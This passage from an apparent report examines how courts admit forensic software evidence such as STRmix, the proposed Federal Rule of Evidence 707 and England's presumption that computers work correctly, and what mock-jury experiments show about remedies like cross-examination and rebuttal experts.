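The last requirement is the most promising for a defendant with an unusual sample. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), STRmix linked a man to a gun although he had supposedly contributed only 7 per cent of the DNA in a three-person mixture. The trial judge excluded the result, but a federal appeals court reversed, holding that it met Rule 702. A general record of accuracy gives little assurance about such a small contribution, because STRmix and TrueAllele agree less often when a person has left little DNA.

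The drafters amended the rule in 2023 because many judges had been leaving jurors to consider these requirements when weighing the evidence. Judges should now be more willing to ask whether the laboratory has tested the program on samples as faint and mixed as the one in the case. The judge in the Hillary case excluded the STRmix results because the police laboratory had not done such tests.

Courts have excluded results for other reasons too. In *State v. Rochat* (2022), New Jersey's appeals court held that the prosecution had not clearly shown that scientists accepted the Forensic Statistical Tool or the technique used to copy very small amounts of DNA. The remaining evidence wasn't overwhelming, according to the New Jersey Courts summary. Lesley reports that a Minnesota judge excluded a facial recognition result because the algorithm didn't "consistently produce accurate results". But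 in *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (2025), a New Jersey Superior Court judge refused to exclude results from two versions of STRmix.

New Jersey has since replaced *Frye* in criminal cases with a test closer to *Daubert*. In 2026 its highest court ordered a hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence, holding that a century of acceptance by judges was not enough, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*. If courts can reopen the question for fingerprints, a software vendor can hardly rely indefinitely on earlier rulings in its favour.

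### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies only to expert witnesses, so a prosecutor might avoid it by presenting a program's result through an officer who, in Furman's words, merely "pressed the button" and can't say how the program works. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the proposal, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if it would count as expert opinion coming from a person.

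The committee received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that the word "machine" in proposed Rule 707 was so vague that a computer printout could qualify. The American Bar Association considered the rule redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers asked the committee to pause because the technology was changing so quickly.

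Other critics feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer a program's output without any human expert. The law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The lack of a rule doesn't keep such evidence out, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that lawyers were already doing this, especially in criminal cases.

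In May 2026 the committee settled on a new draft, which Furman's report sets out. The draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in "exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would also have to give reasonable notice.

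An explanatory note lists what judges should examine, including whether the training data suit the people involved and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system. Under the note, a judge should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the program reached it, but could still admit it if an expert describes the training and shows a low error rate. This is less demanding than Garrett and Rudin's proposal, since it could allow a well-tested black box. The note also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

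The redraft would make little difference to the main programs disputed in court. Analysts normally testify as experts about STRmix and TrueAllele results, so Rule 702 already applies. Prosecutors did not plan to offer the facial recognition searches as evidence against Arteaga and Miles, so neither rule would have helped either man. Rule 707 would matter most if police began presenting a match directly to jurors.

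The committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment. It scheduled a symposium with technical experts and lawyers for 15 October 2026 to consider whether any rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 is still a draft. New federal evidence rules usually take effect in December, more than two years after they are published in August, so even a draft published in August 2027 would probably not apply before December 2029.

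### The English presumption

English law, by contrast, presumes that a computer producing ordinary records was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this requirement impractical and thought most computer errors would be obvious or come from data entry mistakes. Parliament repealed it, and courts fell back on the older presumption that applied to machines.

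A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable. But the organisation that runs the computer usually has that evidence. The subpostmasters prosecuted by the Post Office had the most reason to question Horizon, but the presumption was hard for them to rebut because the Post Office didn't disclose problems it knew about in the software.

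Rule 707 might not have helped them either. Its May 2026 definition of artificial intelligence covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, but an accounting program like Horizon mostly records transactions. The broader phrase "machine-generated" would have been more likely to cover Horizon, but it would also have covered printouts that nobody has reason to doubt.

Britain's Ministry of Justice began reviewing the presumption that computers work correctly in January 2025, with a call for evidence that closed in April. The ministry proposed leaving routine material, such as text messages and digital photographs, out of any change. Restoring the old requirement to prove that every computer was working properly would be a burden, since almost every modern prosecution uses digital records.

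The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists had already proposed a compromise. Anyone relying on a computer's records would first disclose its known faults and the results of any audits. That party would have to prove the records were reliable only if these disclosures raised doubts. This resembles New Jersey's approach to facial recognition, in which basic disclosure comes first and the defence needs a specific reason to ask for more. In both systems, the defence depends on the first disclosure being complete, and it may have no way to tell what is missing.

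## Do cross-examination, defence experts and instructions correct jurors' judgments?

Even if a judge admits a forensic result, the defence can cross-examine the expert, call its own expert or ask the judge to warn the jury. Researchers have tested these remedies, mostly with fingerprint evidence. Several make mock jurors more doubtful, but that doesn't necessarily make their judgments more accurate.

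Suppose 70 per cent of jurors convict on a match, whether it is strong or weak. One remedy lowers that to 50 per cent for both kinds of match. Another leaves it at 70 per cent for a strong match and lowers it to 30 per cent for a weak one. Both remedies bring the average down to 50 per cent, but only the second helps jurors tell good evidence from bad.

A remedy that makes jurors more doubtful of all forensic evidence can improve their judgments when they trust it too much. But mock jurors have often given DNA matches too little weight, and more doubt would make that mistake worse. An experiment can show whether a remedy helps jurors tell strong evidence from weak only if it varies the strength of the evidence as well as the remedy, and few experiments do.

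### Cautious wording and warnings from the judge

The mildest remedy is for the prosecution's expert to speak more carefully. In *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, Garrett and Mitchell (2013) gave 1,252 people online a short account of a robbery by a masked man, with either one of 15 versions of a fingerprint examiner's testimony or no testimony. An examiner who said only that the prints matched had about the same effect as one who said that the chance of two people sharing a fingerprint was one in 10 to the 86th power.

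People notice when an expert stops short of declaring a match. CSAFE's *Mt. Everest—We Are Going to Lose Many* summarises a firearms study in which 1,420 people read one of seven conclusions. Compared with an inconclusive result, a match tripled the rate of guilty verdicts, however the expert phrased it. The rate only doubled when the expert said the defendant's gun "cannot be excluded" as the source. The smaller increase makes sense, since many other guns might not be excluded either.

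Jurors don't always rank phrases as experts intend. In an experiment that Garrett and Mitchell describe, testimony that a bite mark "matched" the defendant's teeth, or was "consistent with" them, was more persuasive than testimony that it was a "probable" match, which dentists consider a stronger conclusion. *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* (Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen, 2022) describes another experiment, in which people became *less* inclined to think the defendant guilty when experts expressed weak support for guilt in words.

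Giving jurors numbers doesn't solve this problem either. In their experiment with the fingerprint program FRStat, Garrett and colleagues found that people gave less weight only to the weakest match.

Judges' warnings have done no better. In McQuiston-Surrett and Saks's study of hair comparison, an instruction about the method's limits did not change people's estimates of whether the hair was the defendant's. *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials* reports that a model instruction on DNA evidence recommended by the Australian Law Reform Commission was ineffective in a controlled experiment. These results give little reason to expect much from the warning about machine-generated evidence suggested in the draft of Rule 707. Jurors also can't learn from a general warning whether the result in their case is weak.

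### Cross-examination and admitting error

Cross-examination has had mixed results. It made no difference in the hair study or in a shoeprint study by Koehler. CSAFE reports that in a second firearms study, with 1,260 people, it did not consistently lead them to discount the expert's conclusion.

Garrett and Mitchell found a clearer effect when the examiner admitted that he could be wrong. In their second study, 689 Americans read that the robber had dropped his gun and that a print on its handle matched the defendant's. In one version, the examiner said he had never made a mistake and that the chance that someone else had left the print was "infinitesimal". In the other, he said that examiners sometimes make mistakes and that the print might not be the defendant's. On average, participants put the chance that the defendant had left the print at 76 per cent after the confident testimony and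 68 per cent after the admission. It made no significant difference whether the examiner volunteered the admission or made it under cross-examination.

The admission didn't necessarily make people more accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a test in which fingerprint examiners declared a match for 409 of 444 pairs of prints from the same person and for 3 of 444 pairs from different people, so a reported match has a likelihood ratio of 409 ÷ 3, or about 136. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 10 that two prints came from the same person should be about 93 per cent sure after a reported match. The average estimate was already below that after the confident testimony, and the admission lowered it further. Prints from real crime scenes may be harder to compare than those in the test, and if so, lower estimates would be justified. But the study used only one print, so it can't show whether an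 admission has more effect when the evidence is poor.

Schweitzer's federally funded study, *Communicating Forensic Science* (2016), used more realistic trials. It tested 904 people online and 876 in person. The in-person participants watched a 35-to-40-minute filmed trial, then deliberated in groups of six to eight. One trial was for a rape in which the attacker had bitten the victim, and the other was for an attempted murder in which someone had left fingerprints on a mug.

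In one of the experiments, some jurors heard the expert concede that forensic identifications can be wrong. The concession made them less confident in the bite mark evidence and less likely to convict, but it made them consider the fingerprint evidence somewhat stronger. Schweitzer attributes the difference to what people already believed about the two methods. Perhaps an expert in a trusted field seems more honest after admitting that mistakes happen.

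Bite-mark comparison has a much weaker scientific basis than fingerprint comparison, so jurors adjusted in roughly the right direction. But they probably did so because of beliefs they already held, since hearing that the method had been scientifically tested made no difference. Jurors may have no useful beliefs about a new method, in which case the same concession could push them either way.

More specific admissions may work better. Thompson and Scurich had a bite mark expert admit that his analysis was subjective, or that he had seen information about the case that could have biased him. According to Knowt's *Study Notes*, a student's summary of the research, jurors then found him less credible and were less likely to convict. Not every examiner has seen biasing information, so admitting it could help jurors tell a careful comparison from a careless one.

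### Calling a rival expert

A defence expert can do more than raise questions. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 adults a mock robbery trial and tested three kinds of reply to the prosecution's fingerprint expert. One defence expert explained how subjective fingerprint comparison is and how it can go wrong. Another had examined the print and considered it too poor to compare. A third had compared it and concluded that the defendant could not have left it. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025) gives the conviction rates:

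| What mock jurors heard | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Prosecution expert and a critique of the method | 58% |
| Prosecution expert and an inconclusive finding | 38% |
| Prosecution expert and an exclusion | 32% |

The fingerprint match raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points. The critique of the method removed about a third of that increase, the inconclusive finding nearly three-quarters and the exclusion about 85 per cent. Mitchell said that the last two "completely neutralized" the fingerprint evidence, according to CSAFE. That slightly exaggerates their effect, since the conviction rate was still 14 and 8 points higher, respectively, than with no fingerprint.

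One examiner's match and another's exclusion may not cancel out. In the test with 444 pairs of each kind, examiners missed 35 true matches and made only 3 false ones. An exclusion therefore had a likelihood ratio of 35 ÷ 441, or about 0.08. Multiplying this by the match's ratio of 136 gives a combined ratio of about 11 in favour of the defendant being the source. This assumes two equally skilled examiners who make their mistakes independently. Their disagreement suggests that the print is difficult, so the match deserves less weight than this calculation gives it. Even so, mock jurors whose judgments return almost to where they started may be discounting the match too much.

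Mitchell and Garrett didn't vary the quality of the print, so their study can't show whether jurors would reject a bad rebuttal. A defence expert who wrongly called a clear print unusable might have been just as persuasive. Still, an honest expert could call a print too poor only when it was, but could criticise the method in any fingerprint case. The inconclusive and exclusion rebuttals can therefore help jurors tell strong evidence from weak, if jurors can recognise which expert to believe. Hans and Saks (2018) warn in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* that jurors and judges may have difficulty resolving conflicts between experts.

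The effect also depended on the jurors' values. Among people who considered wrongful convictions worse than wrongful acquittals, the inconclusive finding lowered the average estimate of the chance of guilt from 73 to 55 per cent. Among those who considered wrongful acquittals worse, it lowered the estimate only from 81 to 69 per cent. Considering wrongful acquittals worse is a reason to convict at a lower probability of guilt, but it has no bearing on how convincing a smudged print is.

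CSAFE suggests that rebuttal experts may be more effective than cross-examination. That is plausible given the weak results for cross-examination elsewhere, but this experiment didn't compare the two. Deliberation could also change how jurors respond to conflicting evidence. In another of Schweitzer's experiments, forensic evidence that pointed away from the defendant had little influence on jurors at first. After they discussed the case, it influenced them nearly as much as the expert's certainty did.

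### Teaching jurors about DNA

Jurors might judge forensic evidence better if they understood it. Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson (2010), in *Improving jury understanding and use of expert DNA evidence*, tested an 18-minute tutorial in the simulated homicide trial with 470 Australian mock jurors. An expert, introduced by either the judge or the prosecutor, gave the tutorial as part of her testimony, with or without visual aids. She started with the structure of DNA and worked up to the meaning of the random match probability. Six groups received a version of the tutorial, and a seventh heard only that the DNA tests had been inconclusive.

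Before the trial, people answered about 24 per cent of 19 questions on DNA correctly. Those who had the tutorial then got 61 per cent of the same questions right. But the group without it also improved, from 22 to 38 per cent, perhaps because the first test had made them curious. The tutorial therefore seems to account for about 21 of the 37 points gained by those who had it.

The tutorial taught people much more about how laboratories produce a DNA profile (a gain of 52 per cent) than about what a match means (18 per cent). This is unfortunate, because jurors need to understand the random match probability to weigh the evidence, but rarely need to know the structure of DNA. People who found the tutorial easier to follow learned less. So did frequent viewers of CSI, even after allowing for their education, though they were no more or less likely to convict.

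The experiment can't show whether the tutorial changed verdicts, because everyone who heard about the match also received the tutorial. Of those who scored lowest after the tutorial, 65 per cent convicted, compared with 54 per cent of those who scored highest. That gap could be due to chance. People who scored well may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they followed the defence's arguments.

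After a purely spoken tutorial, 75 per cent of the less knowledgeable jurors convicted, compared with 47 per cent of the more knowledgeable ones. With visual aids throughout, the figures were 55 and 62 per cent. Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson conclude that the visual aids brought the less knowledgeable jurors' verdicts into line with everyone else's. But they grouped jurors by scores measured after the tutorial, so the visual aids may have affected who ended up in which group. It is also unclear which conviction rate was right. Everyone heard the same random match probability of one in a billion, so the study can't show whether better-informed jurors would have distinguished it from a much weaker match.

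In *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors*, LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues (2023) tested a video on how experts should testify. People who watched it gave lower ratings to five pieces of testimony that broke US Justice Department guidelines. They may have recognised the violations, or the video may just have made them warier of experts. Their ratings of proper testimony would show which explanation is correct.

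Practical aids seem to help jurors less. The Delaware experiment on mitochondrial DNA also tested note-taking, written questions to an expert and a checklist, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*. Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson report that such measures did not eliminate jurors' difficulties.

### Telling jurors how often examiners are right

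*The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions* (Mitchell and Garrett, 2019) found that people tend to assume fingerprint examiners are proficient unless told otherwise. One remedy is to give jurors the examiners' test results. Ribeiro and colleagues compared this with giving them a likelihood ratio. In their first experiment, 738 people, nearly all in England, read about a murder and a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill. Half received one of five likelihood ratios, and the rest read how many of 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs of prints examiners had judged correctly.

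People's estimates that the print was the defendant's rose much more steeply with the test results than with the likelihood ratios. The researchers concluded that test results produce better calibrated judgments. But the two sets of figures didn't cover the same range of strength, as Bayes' rule shows for someone who starts from even odds:

| Level | Examiners right | Probability this requires | Likelihood ratio | Probability this requires |
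|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5 | 83% |
| 2 | 63% | 63% | 55 | 98% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 550 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 88% | 88% | 5,500 | 99.98% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | At least 550,000 | Over 99.99% |

The weakest test results made the fingerprint evidence worthless, while even the lowest likelihood ratio was moderately informative. Under Bayes' rule, the trend in people's answers should therefore be about 3.5 times as steep for the test results as for the likelihood ratios. It was about 3.7 times as steep, so the experiment doesn't show that people understood likelihood ratios any worse than test results.

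The second experiment gives stronger support for telling jurors about examiners' test results. Some of its 499 participants received a likelihood ratio of 5.5 million and were told that examiners were right only 63 per cent of the time. An error rate that high makes the ratio almost irrelevant, as it does with DNA, so someone who began at even odds should end at about 63 per cent. These participants' average estimate was 66 per cent, compared with 63 per cent among people who received only the poor test results. Among participants who received the same ratio but were told that examiners were right 99 per cent of the time, the average was 90 per cent.

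This is the clearest evidence that a remedy can help people tell strong evidence from weak. The jurors weren't overly impressed by the 5.5 million, and they responded to the examiners' record. However, an examiner who is right 63 per cent of the time is an extreme case, and jurors may respond less to the difference between 99 and 99.9 per cent. Schweitzer's jurors ignored whether a method had been tested at all, perhaps because a general statement about testing is harder to use than a count of right and wrong answers.

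### Would these remedies work for software?

These experiments were about human experts. Studies that test the same remedies on software evidence are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026, so applying the results to software requires inference. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) discusses the obstacles to cross-examining a program, but it is a legal analysis, not an experiment with jurors.

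Cross-examination will probably achieve less when the witness only ran the program. A fingerprint examiner can explain why she disregarded a difference between two prints, but an analyst who has never seen a program's code can concede that software makes mistakes and often can't say whether it made one in the case at hand. If the program analyses DNA, which jurors already trust, they might respond to that general concession as they did with fingerprints, and if the method is new to them, as they did with bite marks. Algorithm aversion could also lead jurors to distrust a good program too much after hearing the concession.

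A defence fingerprint examiner needs little more than the two prints, but a defence expert who wants to re-examine a program's result depends on what the other side provides. The Champion (2018), a magazine for defence lawyers, describes several levels of review. An expert can run the program as an ordinary user would, study its design and testing documents, check which errors people have reported, or read the source code. Running it with different settings might show that the result depends heavily on them, and the testing documents might show that the sample was fainter than any the laboratory had tried. Either finding would be close to an inconclusive finding about a fingerprint, and an expert could reach it without the source code.

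Reading the code can reveal other problems. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* reports that Nathan Adams, the first defence expert to review New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool, found a hidden function in it. Without any of this material, the defence may have only a general critique of software. General critiques were the least effective kind of rebuttal in the fingerprint study, and they apply as much to a program's good results as to its bad ones.

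The defence could also run a second program. Cybergenetics ran five other programs on DNA from a gun to support TrueAllele's result, according to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*. But a second program may give a very different number, as happened in the California drug case. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a likelihood ratio of a million makes it 99.9 per cent probable that the defendant contributed DNA, while a ratio of 20 makes it only 2 per cent probable. A juror who thinks either program equally likely to be right might settle on about 51 per cent. The programs' records on similar samples of known origin would be a better guide.

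Test results may be easier to provide for software than for people, since a laboratory can run a program on many known samples. An expert could tell jurors how often the program strongly supported a match for contributors and for non-contributors when mixtures were as faint as the one in the case. But jurors may not use these figures as they would for a human examiner. The people in Ribeiro and colleagues' first experiment who received test results also read that the decision was made "by a human examiner, not a computer". An easy test would be to repeat the experiment with the same figures but attribute the decision to a computer.
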